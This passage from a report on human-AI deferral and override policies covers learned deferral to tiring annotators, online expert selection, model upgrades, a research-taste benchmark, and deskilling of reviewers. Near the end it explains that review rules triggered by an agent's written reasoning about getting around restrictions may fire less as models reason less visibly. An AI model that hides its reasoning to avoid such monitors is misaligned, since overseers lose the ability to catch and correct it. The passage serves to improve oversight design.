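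The CIFAR-10 experiment used simulated experts whose accuracy over 50 pictures followed the records of three real annotators. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system with an ordinary deferral policy and with the recurrent version.

| Annotator | Ordinary policy | Recurrent, with feedback | Recurrent, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| No. 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
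| No. 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The last column shows that, surprisingly, a policy that gets no feedback on whether the human was right does almost as well. It has learned from the training data at what point in a session each annotator becomes less accurate. Annotator 454's accuracy, for example, drops sharply after the thirtieth picture, and the policy stops sending pictures around then. Feedback matters more when the human departs from the usual pattern. When the researchers added an unexpected temporary drop of 15 points to this annotator's accuracy, feedback improved the result by 0.58 percentage points.

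The gains also held when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers. They were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though with 200 answers per person the smallest could be chance. An organisation whose reviewers tire at predictable times could probably get much of this benefit from a timetable. It would need feedback mainly for days when the timetable is wrong.

On chest X-rays, the simulated radiologist grew tired over each working day and recovered partly after the midday break, a pattern based on a published study of radiology residents. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating patients with a finding from those without. The recurrent policy raised the average score over 14 findings from 0.792 to 0.836. With a pattern taken from emergency work, it raised the average from 0.774 to 0.806. Gains were largest for findings the classifier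 was bad at, such as fractures. But the researchers exaggerated the radiologist's drift to make differences between the methods visible, so a hospital should not expect gains of this size.

Mou and colleagues also warn that an employer could use such records of correctness to monitor individual workers. If staff suspect this, they may avoid difficult cases or dispute the outcomes, which would make the records less useful for deferral.

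### Learning while experts come and go

Dang and colleagues' system has no separate training phase. It avoids the feedback trap by sometimes choosing at random, which is called exploration, so every available option always has some chance of being tried.

The share of random choices in the schedule behind the main guarantee falls as cases accumulate, to 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth. The first 1,000 cases include about 150 random choices. Each is drawn from all possible answers as well as all experts, so in a test with four news categories and three experts, four in seven random choices produced a random category. That is harmless for sorting news, but a hospital would have to limit the random choice to the model's best answer or a competent person.

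Regret is the extra loss the system incurs because it has to learn, measured as its total loss minus that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. If the system's loss over 1,000 cases is 70 and the best fixed policy's would have been 57, the regret is 13. Under technical assumptions, Dang and colleagues prove that expected regret grows no faster than the number of cases to the power of two thirds. With eight times as many cases, the limit on expected regret is about four times as high, so the limit on the average per case halves.

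The average can stay low even when results are bad for a month after an upgrade. The falling exploration rate makes this more likely, because a system that has run smoothly for a million cases very rarely tries its less favoured options. It would be sensible to raise the rate again whenever the model or the team changes.

In the hardest version of the news test, all three simulated experts gradually swapped specialities while their availability varied. The system kept choosing experts who were mostly right, and its overall accuracy rose as the experts drifted. The researchers used a different updating method in these experiments than in their proofs, so the results support the general approach more than the exact guarantee.

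### When the model itself changes

Mou and colleagues hold the classifier fixed and let only the human change, which is the reverse of an upgrade. Dang and colleagues' system updates its classifier after each case, but gradually. Montreuil and colleagues' method for correcting an expert's answers also lets the model keep learning. It assumes that the outcome becomes known every time, so the system can score its own prediction even when it has consulted an expert, but it cannot score the experts it did not ask. Shadow outputs involve the same imbalance, since recording the machine's predictions takes almost no extra effort, while human judgments have to be requested.

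Three of the seven methods compared with the proposed method were designed for changing conditions. One gave older results less weight, and two restarted learning when a detector signalled a change. All three had to use the experts' answers unchanged, so their worse results don't show which approach copes best with change.

None of these methods was tested on an abrupt replacement of the model. A correction learned with the old model may be wrong for the new one because it depends on how far the expert and the model disagree. A large disagreement often meant that the old model was wrong if that model was poor, but after an upgrade it more often means that the expert is wrong. A policy that estimates the human's accuracy separately from the model's is easier to carry over, since the organisation can keep the human's estimate and replace only the model's.

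Staff also have to relearn the model after an update. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but the people using it less successful. Users learn from experience when to trust a system, and that experience misleads them if an update changes where the system makes errors. The paper measures an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. It proposes training new models with an extra penalty for errors the old one did not make, though this sacrifices some accuracy.

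In the invented example, the old model was right on 855 type A cases. If the two models' errors are independent, about 34 of the new model's 36 errors fall among those 855, where staff had learned to trust the system. Nearly all the remaining errors are therefore new, even though compatibility is 96%.

New errors may also be concentrated in one group of cases. Suppose 20 of the 36 occur in 50 scans from one type of scanner that the old model handled well. A human would make 6 errors on those scans, so reviewing them would prevent 14 errors, saving €2,800 at a cost of €2,000. The organisation should then drop its rule for type B and write a new one for the scanner, which would reduce the total to 32 errors. It can find such groups by running the new model on old cases and listing those that only the old model got right, then checking whether the pattern holds on new cases.

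### Strong overall, weak at some tasks

General benchmarks are a poor guide to which override rules an upgrade makes unnecessary. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs of proposals written by a model. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Other researchers' scores agreed with the resulting preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

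The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so each score is uncertain by about ten points either way and the benchmark can't reliably rank the models. Even so, models that do very well on other tests scored low on this one, and those scores give a laboratory no reason to drop a rule that people choose between research proposals.

The scores may understate what both the researchers and the model can do. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that researchers spent around ten minutes per proposal, and noted that the model used little text for reasoning and could not search the web. The human agreement rate also limits the model's score, because a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

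Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra is similarly uneven, solving extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted, a problem that had seemed solved. This is one commentator's judgment, but an organisation could test it by replaying its own past ambiguous requests on the model.

Some override rules depend on what a model writes, such as a rule requiring review whenever an agent's written reasoning mentions getting around a restriction. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI's description of GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by ptd (2026) in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, matches this finding. After an upgrade, a rule based on written reasoning may trigger fewer reviews because the model writes less, even if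 it behaves no better. If the number of reviews falls suddenly, reviewers should therefore check the agent's actions. A rule triggered by the actions themselves is less exposed to this problem.

### When people lose practice

The rule itself can also change the human's error rate. If the organisation drops review of type B, its staff no longer practise on those cases, and their error rate may not stay at 12%. Suppose the scanner rule then gives them their only work of this kind, and their error rate rises to 20%. They now make 10 errors on the 50 scans instead of 6. Review prevents 10 errors, worth €2,000, and costs €2,000, so the rule no longer saves anything.

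Colonoscopy provides some evidence that people can lose skill after they start working with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors also still did the examinations themselves, using the AI as an aid. People who stop handling a type of case altogether may lose more skill.

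If staff answer 50 randomly chosen type B cases a month without the model's help and then learn the outcomes, the organisation keeps its estimate of their accuracy up to date and they keep some of their skill. At €40 each, these audits cost €2,000 a month, half as much as the old rule. That is too expensive if the only purpose is to confirm that people are no longer needed, but it may be worth the money if the organisation would have to fall back on them when the model failed or a new version turned out to be faulty.

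Ordinary cases won't prepare people for rare emergencies, so some of the practice should use stored examples of severe ones. Sharing the cases among fewer people keeps each of them in practice and makes their accuracy easier to measure. With fifty cases a month, ten people would get five each, while two would get 25 each. But if only two people handle the cases and both are away, the organisation has nobody in practice to call on.
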